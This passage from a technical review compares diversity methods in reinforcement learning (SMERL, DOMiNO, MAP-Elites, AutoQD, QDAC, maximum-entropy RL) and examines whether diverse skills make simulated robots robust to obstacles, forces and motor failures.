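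For their simulated robots, Kumar and colleagues used five skills, $w = 10$ and an $\varepsilon$ of 10% of the first agent's return. With these settings and a discriminator that assigns 90% to the correct skill, the half-cheetah with a return of 4,400 would get only its task reward, an average of 4.4 per step. The one with a return of 4,600 would get 4.6 plus a bonus of 15.0 per step, so 200 more points of return bring a total bonus of about 15,000. Because the bonus outweighs the task reward above the threshold, a skill can increase its total reward by giving up speed to become more recognisable, until its return drops to 4,500.

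The jump at the threshold can also have the opposite effect. If the discriminator assigns the correct skill a probability of only 10%, the bonus is −6.9 per step, and the skill earning 4,600 ends up with −2.3 per step. It would get more reward by running slightly worse and falling below the threshold. It is hard to tell how often this matters in training, because returns vary and a skill near the threshold may qualify in one episode but not in another.

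Needing a previously trained agent is a practical drawback, because it adds a training run and makes the threshold depend on how well that run went. If the first agent got stuck at 3,000 when 5,000 was possible, the threshold would be 2,700, and skills would start earning the bonus long before they performed well. If the first agent did better than the network shared by all the skills ever could, the bonus might never begin. Kumar and colleagues trained the first agent with a single random seed, so the threshold could be too high or too low by chance.

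SMERL's weight $w$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$ were chosen by trying four weights and three tolerances on the half-cheetah and measuring the return on a track with an obstacle. The settings therefore reflect some knowledge of how the environment might change, even though the skills train in one unchanged environment.

In a simple test, a point had to cross a square arena from one corner to a goal near the opposite corner. Six SMERL skills took clearly different paths, while nearly all of the six skills trained only on the task reward went straight to the goal. On the walker, a two-legged robot that had to move at a set speed, the five skills from one training run scored 894, 856, 855, 854 and 794 in the unchanged environment. Four were within 5% of the best score, and the fifth was 11% below it. The bonus strongly encourages skills to stay above the threshold but doesn't force them to.

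### DOMiNO: distances and adjustable weights

SMERL keeps the discriminator reward, which stops rising once two good gaits are easy to tell apart. The obvious alternative is to reward the distance between gaits.

In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) compared a discrimination reward with distance rewards under the same near-optimality constraint. They trained policies one after another and judged the results by watching them. The discrimination reward produced some variety, but less than the distance rewards did. They suggest that policies trained on the task already differ enough to be told apart, so the discrimination reward changes them little. They computed the probabilities from each policy's average features rather than training a classifier, so a learned discriminator might have behaved differently.

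The discrimination objective is provably a convex function of how often a policy visits each state, so maximising it can end at a poor solution. For example, climbing $x^2$ between −1 and 2 from a starting point of −0.5 leads to −1, where the value is 1, and misses the maximum of 4 at $x = 2$.

DOMiNO, which stands for Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality, trains all its skills at once in a shared network. For each skill $i$, the program keeps a running average $\psi^i$ of features such as joint positions and velocities. Its aim is

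$$\max\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \min_{j \ne i} \lVert \psi^i - \psi^j \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^i \ge \rho\, v^*$$

where $v^i$ is the average task reward of skill $i$, $v^*$ is the best average task reward and $\rho$ is the fraction of it that every skill must earn. The first skill receives only the task reward, and the program uses its current average as $v^*$. DOMiNO therefore doesn't need a separate agent trained beforehand, although a weak first skill would still set a low standard for the others.

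The distance objective leads to a reward for each step:

$$r_d^i(s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot \big(\psi^i - \psi^{j^*}\big)$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ stands for the current features and $j^*$ is the skill whose average features are closest to those of skill $i$. Suppose the only feature is trunk height, and two half-cheetah skills average 0.6 and 0.5 metres. The taller skill receives a reward of $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ for a step at 0.8 metres and 0.05 for a step at 0.5 metres, so it learns to stand taller. For the shorter skill the difference is −0.1, so its reward is negative and crouching brings it closer to zero. If the gap between their averages grows to 0.3 metres, the taller skill's reward for a step at 0.8 metres rises to 0.24. Unlike the discriminator reward, this reward keeps increasing as the skills move apart.

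Averages can also hide differences. A half-cheetah that bobs between 0.4 and 0.8 metres may have the same average height as one that stays at 0.6 metres, and both may have an average vertical velocity of zero. The distance between them on these two features would then be zero, but a discriminator that receives the height at each step could often tell them apart.

Designers who want a particular amount of diversity can use a second version of the reward, modelled on the forces between atoms:

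$$r_d^i(s,a) = \left(1 - \left(\frac{\ell_i}{\ell_0}\right)^{3}\right) \phi(s,a) \cdot \big(\psi^i - \psi^{j^*}\big)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the nearest skill and $\ell_0$ is the desired distance. At half the desired distance the first factor is 0.875, and the skills push each other apart. At the desired distance it is zero, and beyond it the factor becomes negative and pulls them back together.

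To enforce the constraint, the program gives each skill its own adjustable weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$r^i = m_i\, r + (1 - m_i)\, r_d^i$$

$m_i$ rises when a skill earns too little, so the task counts for more, and falls when the skill earns more than required, so diversity counts for more. This is the method of Lagrange multipliers, with $m_i$ computed from the multiplier. The half-cheetah at 4,400 would get a gradually increasing share of task reward until it reached 4,500, while the share for the one at 4,600 would gradually decrease. Neither agent's reward would jump when it crossed the threshold.

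The theory behind this procedure does not fully cover DOMiNO. Maximising distances, like maximising a discrimination reward, is not a convex problem, so the same objection applies. With the three behaviours in the table above, an adjustable weight might also make the agent alternate between the ordinary run and lying down without settling on the unusual gait. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that the problem isn't convex and rely on experiments to show that the method works.

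They ran most of these experiments on walker.stand, where a simulated two-legged robot is rewarded for standing upright. With ten skills and $\rho = 0.9$, the robot learned to stand on both legs or on either one, to hold the free leg forwards or backwards, to spread its legs and to stamp. Lowering $\rho$ loosens the constraint, and this usually made the skills more diverse. It did not always do so when the task was to walk, possibly because walking at half the required standard is less stable and offers fewer distinct ways of moving.

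### The comparison of weighting schemes

Zahavy and colleagues compared four ways of weighting the two rewards on walker.stand. One of them, Reverse SMERL, always pays for diversity and pays for the task only while a skill is below the threshold. For the two half-cheetah skills, the schemes would work like this:

| Scheme | Skill earning 4,400 | Skill earning 4,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $r + w\,r_d$ | $r + w\,r_d$ |
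| SMERL | $r$ | $r + w\,r_d$ |
| Reverse SMERL | $r + w\,r_d$ | $w\,r_d$ |
| DOMiNO | $m\,r + (1-m)\,r_d$, with $m$ rising | $m\,r + (1-m)\,r_d$, with $m$ falling |

The researchers trained sets of ten skills with many settings of each scheme, and plotted the return of each set against its diversity. The weighted sum was hard to control because changing the weight made the results jump from diverse skills that did the task badly to good skills with little diversity, much as in the invented example. DOMiNO's results changed smoothly with $\rho$ and gave the most diversity for the return required.

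SMERL's weighting could match some of these results, but only with the right $w$. A value of 0.5 worked for ten skills, but with any other number of skills it gave sets that maximised the task reward and had no diversity. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that both SMERL and its reverse perform much like DOMiNO when well tuned, so the main advantage of the adjustable weights is that they need less tuning.

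Every scheme in this comparison used DOMiNO's distance reward. The "SMERL" in the plots uses Kumar and colleagues' threshold but not their discriminator, so the comparison provides no evidence about whether a discriminator or a distance reward produces better skills. Zahavy and colleagues do not claim that DOMiNO beats earlier methods.

### MAP-Elites: the best of each kind

Quality-diversity algorithms, which come from evolutionary computation, divide possible behaviours into kinds and look for the best solution of each kind. They don't apply a common threshold to all solutions. The standard example is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*.

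The user first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises what a policy does. For the half-cheetah it might consist of the average trunk height and the share of time that the front foot touches the ground. Dividing each number's range into ten intervals gives a grid of 100 cells. The program fills some of them by running random policies, and then repeats one simple procedure:

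1. It picks an occupied cell at random and copies the policy stored there.
2. It makes random changes to the copy's parameters.
3. It runs the new policy and records its return and its descriptor.
4. It finds the cell that matches the descriptor. If the cell is empty or holds a policy with a lower return, the new policy goes in. Otherwise the program discards it.

Suppose the program copies and alters a policy that earns 3,200, and the altered copy crouches lower and earns 2,100. If the cell for that lower posture is empty, the program stores the copy there even though it earns less than its parent. A later policy with the same posture and a return of 2,600 would replace it. The program would discard another altered copy that earned 3,000 but kept the parent's posture.

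The archive would keep both half-cheetah skills, at 4,400 and 4,600, if they belonged to different cells, but only the second if they shared one. It may also contain policies that earn very little, because a policy competes only with others in its cell. These can still be useful during the search, since altering a policy from one cell may produce a good policy for another. Some cells may stay empty, either because no policy can behave that way or because the search has not found one.

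A discriminator doesn't need the user to define kinds of behaviour in advance, although the choice of its input still determines which differences count. A detailed descriptor needs many cells. If each number is divided into ten intervals, a descriptor of two numbers needs 100 cells and one of six needs a million.

MAP-Elites also needs a great deal of simulation. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) write that it needs "numerous" evaluations to produce varied, high-quality solutions. For a robot, an evaluation usually means at least one full episode, so a million evaluations of the half-cheetah would take a billion steps. MAP-Elites gets one return and one descriptor from each episode, whereas soft actor-critic learns from individual steps and can reuse them. MAP-Elites would therefore probably need many more steps than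 SMERL or DOMiNO, but how many more depends on the task and the number of cells.

Later variants replace the random changes with more directed ones. CMA-MAE draws new policies from several probability distributions and shifts each distribution towards the policies that improved the archive most. PGA-MAP-Elites also uses reinforcement learning gradients to improve policies.

### Descriptors the user doesn't have to write

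*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) removes the need for a hand-designed descriptor. It summarises how often each policy visits different combinations of state and action, then finds the few directions in which the policies in the archive differ most, giving more weight to policies with high returns. CMA-MAE uses these directions as its descriptor, which is updated as the archive grows.

The researchers compared AutoQD with SMERL on six simulated tasks, using three random seeds. One of their measures was the Vendi Score, which counts the effective number of different policies. They also multiplied it by the average return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

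| Task | Vendi Score, AutoQD | Vendi Score, SMERL | Weighted by return, AutoQD | Weighted by return, SMERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 72.37 | 1.29 | 60.23 | 0.97 |
| Half-cheetah | 5.29 | 3.55 | 1.35 | 1.78 |
| Hopper | 4.50 | 3.34 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Swimmer | 16.92 | 2.16 | 6.04 | 0.24 |
| Walker | 8.40 | 3.20 | 7.22 | 2.74 |
| Bipedal walker | 12.17 | 5.54 | 5.16 | 2.11 |

AutoQD's skills were more diverse on every task, and the difference was very large on the ant. On the half-cheetah, SMERL scored higher when the score included return, though results varied too much between seeds to be sure of the ranking. Many of AutoQD's half-cheetah policies slid forwards slowly with small joint movements, which was new but not very useful.

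These scores probably favour AutoQD somewhat. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis measured similarity with the same type of summary that AutoQD uses to find its descriptors, although they used a separate random sample. AutoQD can also store thousands of policies, whereas SMERL's score cannot exceed the number of skills it was given. The comparison still suggests that a small set of skills trained with a discriminator can miss much of the variety that a task allows.

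### Asking for a behaviour

Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (QDAC), combine a descriptor with reinforcement learning and reverse the roles of return and diversity. SMERL and DOMiNO maximise diversity and put a constraint on return. QDAC maximises return and puts the constraint on behaviour:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\phi(s,a)] - z \big\rVert \le \delta$$

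The label $z$ is now a target with a definite meaning. If the features record which feet touch the ground, $z = (0.1, 0.6)$ means that a two-legged robot should have its first foot down 10% of the time and its second foot down 60% of the time. The tolerance $\delta$ determines how closely the robot must match these values.

QDAC trains one network to predict the return from the current state and another to predict the features that the robot will show on average. A third network sets the balance between maximising return and matching the requested features. If the predicted contact rates are $(0.3, 0.6)$, they are 0.2 away from the request, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the program puts more weight on matching the request. Once the prediction is within the tolerance, the weight shifts towards return. Because the balance depends on the state as well as the request, a robot might prioritise speed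 in one posture and footwork in another.

Like DOMiNO, QDAC learns from individual steps, so it avoids evolving policies by trial and error. Someone still has to choose the features. Grillotti and colleagues report that QDAC found 15% more diverse behaviours and performed 38% better than the methods they compared it with on six locomotion tasks.

QDAC would keep training the half-cheetah skills at 4,400 and 4,600 for higher reward, provided each matched its requested behaviour, and neither would have to reach 4,500. If the feature is velocity, the requested behaviour may even be running backwards when the task rewards running forwards. QDAC then searches for the way of running backwards that loses the least reward, and a user who wanted only near-optimal skills would have to discard the result.

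## The argument that diversity makes an agent robust

Kumar and colleagues introduce SMERL with the example of a walk through a forest. Someone who crosses it often gets to know several paths, including slower ones, and can switch when the shortest becomes unavailable. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent may have learned only the shortest. The example is persuasive, but it relies on four premises, and any of them can fail:

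1. Some policy does well in the changed environment.
2. That policy was already close to the best one in the training environment.
3. Training found it and kept it in the set.
4. The agent can work out which policy in the set it is.

A policy must be near-optimal in training because SMERL gives its bonus only to skills that do the task well. A policy that did poorly in training but excelled after the change would be a good fallback, but the bonus gives the agent no incentive to learn it.

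### The changes that SMERL covers

Kumar and colleagues want the set of policies with the highest worst-case return over the test environments. The agent can't train on those environments, because it has access only to the training environment $M$. The theory therefore needs some link between the two. Let $\pi^*_M$ and $\pi^*_{M'}$ be the best policies in $M$ and in a changed environment $M'$. The changed environment belongs to what Kumar and colleagues call the MDP robustness set if it meets two conditions:

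- The policy that is best in $M'$ loses at most $\varepsilon$ in the training environment: $R_M(\pi^*_M) - R_M(\pi^*_{M'}) \le \varepsilon$.
- That policy produces the same distribution of trajectories in $M$ and in $M'$.

If the reward function stays the same, these conditions also guarantee that $M'$ has a good solution. Each trajectory earns the same return in $M$ and $M'$, so the best policy in $M'$ earns at least $R_M(\pi^*_M) - \varepsilon$. If the reward function changes, the best policy in $M'$ may earn very little.

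Suppose each step through the forest gives a reward of $-1$, three routes lead to the goal in 10, 11 and 16 steps, and $\varepsilon = 2$. A policy is near-optimal if it reaches the goal in at most 12 steps.

If a fallen tree blocks the 10-step route, the best remaining policy takes 11 steps. Its return in training would have been only 1 below the best policy's, and it follows the same path with the tree there as it did in training, so the definition covers this change.

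If trees block both shorter routes, the best policy takes 16 steps. In training, that policy would have fallen 6 short of the optimum, so the definition does not cover this change, even though the policy still reaches the goal. The designer could raise $\varepsilon$ to 6 to cover it, but every skill would then be allowed to take 16 steps when no route is blocked.

Now suppose that ice covers the whole forest, and the agent slips and stays where it is on 10% of its steps. The shortest route takes $10/0.9 \approx 11.1$ steps on average and is still the best, and the policy trained on it still works. Because the agent sometimes stays in place, every route now has a different distribution of trajectories, so the second condition fails even though the change does little harm. The definition therefore excludes this mild case as well as the severe one, in which worse ice might make the agent slide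 off the path into places where it never trained, and all its skills could fail together.

### From the definition to the training objective

Kumar and colleagues use four propositions to connect these environments to SMERL's objective. The first is that the best policy for any covered environment is near-optimal in the training environment. The second is the converse, that every deterministic policy that is near-optimal in the training environment is the best policy for some covered environment.

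The original proof of the converse alters the dynamics to favour the chosen policy. Because the definition lets the reward change, a simpler construction keeps the dynamics fixed and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action that the chosen policy would take, and 0 otherwise. The chosen policy is then optimal, and its trajectories are unchanged. Such a reward is artificial, so the proposition shows only that a matching environment exists, not that an agent is likely to encounter one.

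The third proposition replaces the unknown environments with policies that the agent can run in training. The set should solve

$$\max_{\bar\Pi}\; \min_{\hat\pi}\; \max_{\pi \in \bar\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \hat\pi}\big[\log p(\tau \mid \pi)\big]$$

where $\hat\pi$ ranges over the near-optimal deterministic policies. For each of these, the set needs a policy that gives high probability to the same trajectories. The agent can look for such policies in the training environment because the definition requires the trajectories to be the same in both environments.

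According to the fourth proposition, maximising $I(\tau;Z)$ under the near-optimality constraint gives the same set if there are enough labels. For example, with $N$ near-optimal routes and $N$ equally likely labels, the mutual information reaches its maximum, $\log N$, only if every trajectory identifies its label. No two labels can then share a route, so the skills use all $N$ routes. In the forest, two labels are enough to cover the 10-step and 11-step routes.

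"Enough labels" means at least as many as there are near-optimal deterministic policies, and this number can be huge. On an open grid with the goal five cells to the right and five cells up, there are 252 10-step routes, before counting detours. Kumar and colleagues used five or six skills in their SMERL experiments. They note that with too few labels, deciding which policies to keep would require a measure of distance between trajectories. Their proof also assumes deterministic dynamics, and their definitions assume a finite number of states and actions, which excludes robots with continuous joint angles.

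SMERL also replaces whole trajectories with single states. Kumar and colleagues justify this step with the inequality $I(\tau;Z) \ge \sum_t I(s_t;Z)$, which does not hold in general. If two skills stay in different places for ten steps, each state carries $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ nats about the label, so the sum is 6.93, but the most a trajectory can carry about a choice between two labels is 0.693. Dividing the sum by the number of steps gives a correct lower bound, and the same skills maximise both the sum and the average, so the error has little practical effect. Even with this correction, the guarantee applies only to whole trajectories, while SMERL's discriminator receives single states.

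### Is the argument circular?

The definition selects environments whose best policy was near-optimal in training, so a set of all near-optimal policies includes the best one for each of these environments. Kumar and colleagues prove their first proposition in one sentence, noting that it follows from the definition. Checking directly whether a changed environment qualifies would require knowing its best policy, which is what the agent is trying to find.

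Blocked paths do satisfy the definition, and one can often recognise them without solving the new environment, by checking that a good way round exists. Suppose an obstacle changes what happens in only a few states, some near-optimal policy never enters those states, and any policy that runs into the obstacle does worse than this one. Then the best policy in the changed environment must avoid the obstacle, so its trajectories are the same with and without it. Its return is at least that of the near-optimal policy, so it loses at most $\varepsilon$ in training. Both conditions of the definition therefore hold.

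Kumar and colleagues expect their conditions to hold when a change is local and another near-optimal path is available. Their examples are robots that encounter a few new obstacles and recommender systems in which a few items change. They accept that many real changes are not like this.

The reply is less convincing for some of the perturbations in their own experiments. They write that small forces and short motor failures satisfy the definition. But a force on a joint during steps 10 to 15 changes the movement of practically any policy, so the trajectories can't be exactly the same. A motor failure leaves them unchanged only if the policy wasn't going to use that motor, and the half-cheetah test disables four of the six motors. A hurdle is also an awkward case, because the robot moves in a vertical plane and can't go round it. The definition would cover the hurdle if some near-optimal gait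 already cleared that height on an empty track. For forces and motor failures, the definition fits approximately at best, and the propositions don't cover approximate matches.

### What mutual information leaves out

Even if a good fallback exists, the skills may not include it. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, examine which policies mutual information selects when there is no task reward. They represent a policy by the share of discounted time that it spends in each state:

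$$\rho^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P^\pi_t(s)$$

where $P^\pi_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at time $t$. These shares add up to 1, so each policy corresponds to a point in a space with one coordinate per state. The achievable points form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. For a reward that depends only on the state, the return is proportional to the average of $r(s)$ under $\rho^\pi$. This average is linear in the shares, so at least one corner is always optimal. Conversely, every corner is optimal for some reward.

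A small invented example shows what can go missing. An agent starts in a hall between two rooms, with $\gamma = 0.8$. It can go left or right, and then stays in that room for good. It can also wait, which keeps it in the hall with probability 5/6 at each step. Otherwise a gust pushes it into one of the two rooms at random. These three policies are the corners of the polytope:

| Policy | Left room | Right room | Hall | Divergence from the average of "left" and "right" |
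|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.555 |
| Go right | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.555 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.382 |

Mutual information is the average divergence of the skills from their own average:

$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(s \mid z)\,\|\,\rho(s)\big)\big]$$

Going left half the time and right half the time gives 0.555, the best possible value. Adding the waiting policy and using all three equally would lower it to 0.448. If the designer requires three equally likely labels, as in DIAYN, using two for going left and one for going right gives 0.509, which is still better than including the waiting policy. These figures leave out DIAYN's bonus for random actions. If a later task gives a reward of 1 for each step in the hall, waiting scores 0.6 on the table's scale, but either learned skill scores only 0.2.

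Eysenbach and colleagues prove the general version. Skills that maximise mutual information lie at corners of the polytope, so each is optimal for some reward. They are all equally far from their average, and no achievable policy is farther away. There can be at most $|S|$ different skills, where $|S|$ is the number of states, unless extra corners happen to lie at exactly the same distance. This is because the average has $|S|-1$ free coordinates, the common distance is one more unknown, and each skill adds an equation. The polytope can have as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, there can be up to 1,048,576 corners but at most ten different skills, and further labels would duplicate skills already in the set.

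Giving the discriminator actions as well as states raises the limit to $|S| \cdot |A|$ skills, but it does not solve the problem, because the additional skills may spend their time in the same states as before. In a three-state counterexample, maximizing mutual information covered three of the six corners whether or not the discriminator received actions.

SMERL adds a task reward, which this analysis leaves out. If that reward depends only on the state, requiring a minimum average reward cuts the polytope with a plane, and the reasoning about corners still applies to the smaller polytope that remains. Some of the new corners mix good behaviour with bad. In the forest, a skill could take the 16-step route in a third of its episodes and the 10-step route in the rest, averaging exactly 12 steps. Mutual information between labels and states therefore doesn't guarantee that SMERL finds every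 near-optimal fallback, however many labels it has.

The guarantee also assumes that training reaches the best solution. Zahavy and colleagues argue that SMERL's way of switching the bonus on and off is not guaranteed to solve its constrained problem.

### The average of the skills as a starting point

In another sense the skills are the best possible preparation. Imagine that an adversary chooses the new reward after seeing the agent's initial state distribution $\rho$. The agent then moves to a new distribution $\rho'$, and its total cost is

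$$\underbrace{\max_{\rho^+} \mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho'}[r(s)]}_{\text{regret}} \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho' \,\|\, \rho)$$

The regret is the reward that the agent still misses compared with the best policy, and the divergence measures how far the agent had to move from its starting distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the starting distribution with the lowest worst-case total of regret and divergence is the average over the skills that maximise mutual information. The agent can produce this average by picking one of these skills at random at the start of each episode.

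Choosing a start is like choosing a site for a fire station so that the farthest house is as near as possible. In the hall example, the average of going left and going right has a worst-case distance of 0.555. A start that spends equal time in all three places has a worst-case distance of 0.598, because it is farther from the policies that go straight to one room.

This result is about changes of reward under fixed dynamics, so it doesn't directly show that an agent can cope with a fallen tree. It also assumes that the agent can adjust its state distribution directly and exactly, a model of adaptation that Eysenbach and colleagues call idealised. A real agent changes the parameters of a network and has to explore to find out how each change affects the states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues also treat each skill as having its own parameters, whereas practical methods share one network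 among all the skills, which may make some state distributions unreachable. Most importantly for SMERL, the theorem is about choosing a starting point for further learning, so it doesn't support trying each skill once and keeping the best.

### Finding the right skill after the change

With deterministic routes, one trial of each skill is enough to find the best one. With luck involved, it may not be.

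Suppose one skill reaches the goal in 90% of episodes after a change and another in 60%. The agent tries each once and keeps the one that succeeds. If both succeed or both fail, it chooses at random. Overall, it picks the better skill with probability 0.65, so its average success rate afterwards is 79.5%, compared with 90% if it always picked the better skill. More trials would improve the choice. Adding more skills makes the set more likely to contain a good fallback, but also gives the agent more candidates to test.

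### Randomness within one policy

A single policy can also hold several ways of doing a task if it acts randomly. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which includes soft actor-critic, encourages this randomness with an entropy bonus. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that training this way protects the policy against certain changes in reward and dynamics.

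For reward changes, they consider an adversary who may lower the reward, but not by too much overall. One of their examples is a choice between two actions that pay 2 and 1. Let the adversary replace these with any rewards $\tilde r_1$ and $\tilde r_2$ that satisfy

$$e^{2-\tilde r_1} + e^{1-\tilde r_2} \le 2$$

which is the smallest set of this form that includes the original rewards. The adversary can hold an agent that always takes the first action to 1.31. The maximum-entropy policy takes it 73% of the time and is sure of at least 1.62. Under the original rewards, this policy earns 1.73 instead of 2, so it gives up some ordinary reward for a better worst case.

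The theorem for changed dynamics is harder to apply. If a user wants robust performance on a positive reward $r$ over $T$ steps, the agent should train on a pessimistic version of it:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s,a) + H[S' \mid s,a]$$

The logarithm makes very large rewards count for less, and the entropy term favours states where the next state is already uncertain. Maximum-entropy training on $\bar r$ maximises a lower bound on worst-case performance under $r$. Calculating $\bar r$ usually requires knowing the dynamics, although the entropy term can be dropped if the noise is the same everywhere.

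The guarantee covers new dynamics $\tilde p$ whose divergence from the original dynamics $p$ stays within a budget $\epsilon$, on average over trajectories. For one trajectory the divergence is

$$\sum_{s_t \in \tau} \log \iint \frac{p(s' \mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s' \mid s_t,a)}\, da\, ds'$$

The budget $\epsilon$ is at least as large as the total entropy of the policy's actions, so the guarantee covers a wider range of changes when the policy is more random. An adversary may use the budget for large changes in a few states or small changes in many. In a one-dimensional example, Eysenbach and Levine double the variance of the noise and shift every next state by $\beta$. The guarantee covers this if $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 + 5.65 \le \epsilon$, so a budget of 7.65 permits a shift of up to 2.

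Extra noise and small shifts resemble the ice in the forest, which SMERL's definition excludes. A fallen tree, by contrast, makes a previously possible transition impossible, so $\tilde p$ is zero there and the divergence becomes infinite. A random policy may still get around an obstacle. Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this with a robot that pushes a puck along many different routes, but this theorem does not explain the policy's success when the obstacle is impassable.

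The two approaches also behave differently after a failure. Suppose a random policy takes the 10-step and 11-step routes equally often, and a tree blocks the shorter one. If the agent cannot get back to the other route once it reaches the tree, it will keep failing in half its episodes. An agent with two separate skills would fail once during its trials and then always take the 11-step route. The random policy needs no trial period or observed reward, so it suits tasks that allow only one attempt.

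SMERL trains its skills with soft actor-critic, which encourages random actions, but Kumar and colleagues removed this randomness in their tests by running each skill's average action. The tested skills may therefore have lacked the protection that randomness can give. Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness requires a fairly large entropy bonus. Their theorem partly supports DIAYN's claim that random skills withstand perturbations, but only for the pessimistic reward and the changes the theorem covers.

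### Sets trained against the worst reward

Another option is to define robustness first and train a set for it directly. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, assume that the dynamics never change and that every possible reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r_w = w \cdot \phi$. If $\psi^i$ holds the average features of policy $i$, its value under weights $w$ is $\psi^i \cdot w$. They look for the set that solves

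$$\max_{\Pi}\; \min_{\lVert w \rVert \le 1}\; \max_{i}\; \psi^i \cdot w$$

The method starts with a policy trained on a random reward. It then finds the reward on which the current set of policies does worst, trains a new policy on that reward, and adds it to the set. It stops when no new policy would improve the worst case. Zahavy and colleagues prove that the worst-case value rises with every policy added. After a change, the agent needs the new weights $w$, from which it can calculate the best policy in the set without any trial episodes.

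In a 10 by 10 grid with different kinds of items to collect or avoid, the method produced policies that visited different items. It doesn't optimise for average performance, but when tested on 500 random rewards, it needed a set of four policies to reach an average value of 0.1, while two simpler ways of choosing training rewards needed seven and nine.

If exactly one of $d$ features is active at each step, no set of policies can achieve a worst-case value above $-1/\sqrt{d}$, however diverse it is. The averages in $\psi^i$ always add up to 1, so an adversary can give every policy this value by setting every weight to $-1/\sqrt{d}$. With two features, the limit is −0.707.

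A single policy may reach the same limit. Suppose one policy always activates the first feature and another always activates the second. Their joint worst case is −0.707, the same as that of one random policy that divides its time equally between the features. Zahavy and colleagues showed in their later work on diverse near-optimal policies that, if random policies are allowed, one policy is always enough to solve this worst-case problem. This weakens the link between robustness and diversity. The pair does better on more favourable rewards, but the worst-case value doesn't reflect this. For example, if the reward gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, the pair scores 1 and the random policy scores 0.5.

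### What each approach protects against

| Approach | Changes covered by the theory | What the agent needs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SMERL's set of skills | Changes whose best policy was near-optimal in training and behaves the same | Trial episodes with an observed reward |
| Average of mutual-information skills | A new reward that depends on the state, with the same dynamics | Further learning |
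| Random actions in one policy | Limited changes in reward, or in dynamics with a pessimistic training reward | Nothing |
| Set trained against the worst reward | New weights on known features, with the same dynamics | The new weights |

Only SMERL's theory covers a completely blocked path, and it assumes that a suitable alternative was nearly as good in training. None of these theories covers a change that makes every learned behaviour useless.

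Kumar and colleagues caution that because SMERL learns several ways to maximise a task reward, its behaviour can be only as robust and predictable as that reward is faithful to the intended task. In the forest, the reward depends only on the number of steps. Suppose the 11-step route crosses a bed of young trees that the designer wants to protect but forgot to include in the reward. An agent with one policy would take the 10-step route and never damage them. SMERL would reward a skill for taking the other route because it is distinguishable and only one step longer. If something blocked the shorter route, the agent would walk over the young trees, and this would count as a success under the theory.

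## Tests on robots under changed conditions

A set of skills has an advantage over a single policy even if nobody trained it to be diverse, because the agent can keep whichever skill does best. Suppose that after some change, the scores of policies trained in the same way are normally distributed with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and that the agent always identifies the best policy. The best of five policies will then average about 616, the best of ten about 654, and the best of 1,000 about 824. If all the policies behave identically, the standard deviation is zero and there is no gain. Training for diversity is supposed to help by making the policies differ more. Testing this requires comparing a diverse set with an equally large set trained without a diversity reward and given the same number of trials. Not every experiment includes this control.

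### Obstacles, forces and dead motors

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated robots. The half-cheetah had to reach a goal 3 metres ahead within an episode of 500 steps, and at each step it lost reward equal to its distance from the goal. The walker and the hopper had to move forwards at a target speed in episodes of 200 steps. All three trained in an unchanged environment and then faced three perturbations, each at a range of strengths:

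- An obstacle stood on the track, with a height between 0 and 0.6.
- A force pushed against one joint from step 10 to step 15. It went up to 1,900 for the half-cheetah and 190 for the other two.
- Some of the motors stopped working at step 10 and stayed off for up to 100 steps. This affected four motors on the half-cheetah and two on each of the others.

A 100-step failure lasts for a fifth of the half-cheetah's episode but half of the walker's or hopper's, so it is much harsher for the walker and hopper.

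The agent tried each of its five skills once, then ran the best one for five more episodes. Its score was the average return over those five episodes. Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. For every robot and every type of perturbation, SMERL did at least as well as a single policy trained with soft actor-critic, and its return fell less as the perturbation grew. Under the largest perturbations, all methods failed in most of the tests.

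SMERL was also ahead when the perturbation was small. Small perturbations require little robustness, so some of that lead may come from picking the best of five policies.

The plots show each method's average with a band of half a standard deviation on either side, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The band is narrower than one standard error, which is 0.58 standard deviations with three seeds. If the results are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval would extend about 2.5 standard deviations each way, five times as far as the band. A gap between two bands is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

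Kumar and colleagues also give the scores of the individual skills for one training run. These are the half-cheetah's scores under a force. The last column, calculated from the others, is the gain from switching to the best skill instead of staying with skill 5, which was the best in training:

| Force | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
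| 0 | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 | 0 |
| 100 | −88.9 | −92.8 | −87.5 | −107.8 | −83.8 | 0 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1,238.7 | −424.1 | 201.4 |
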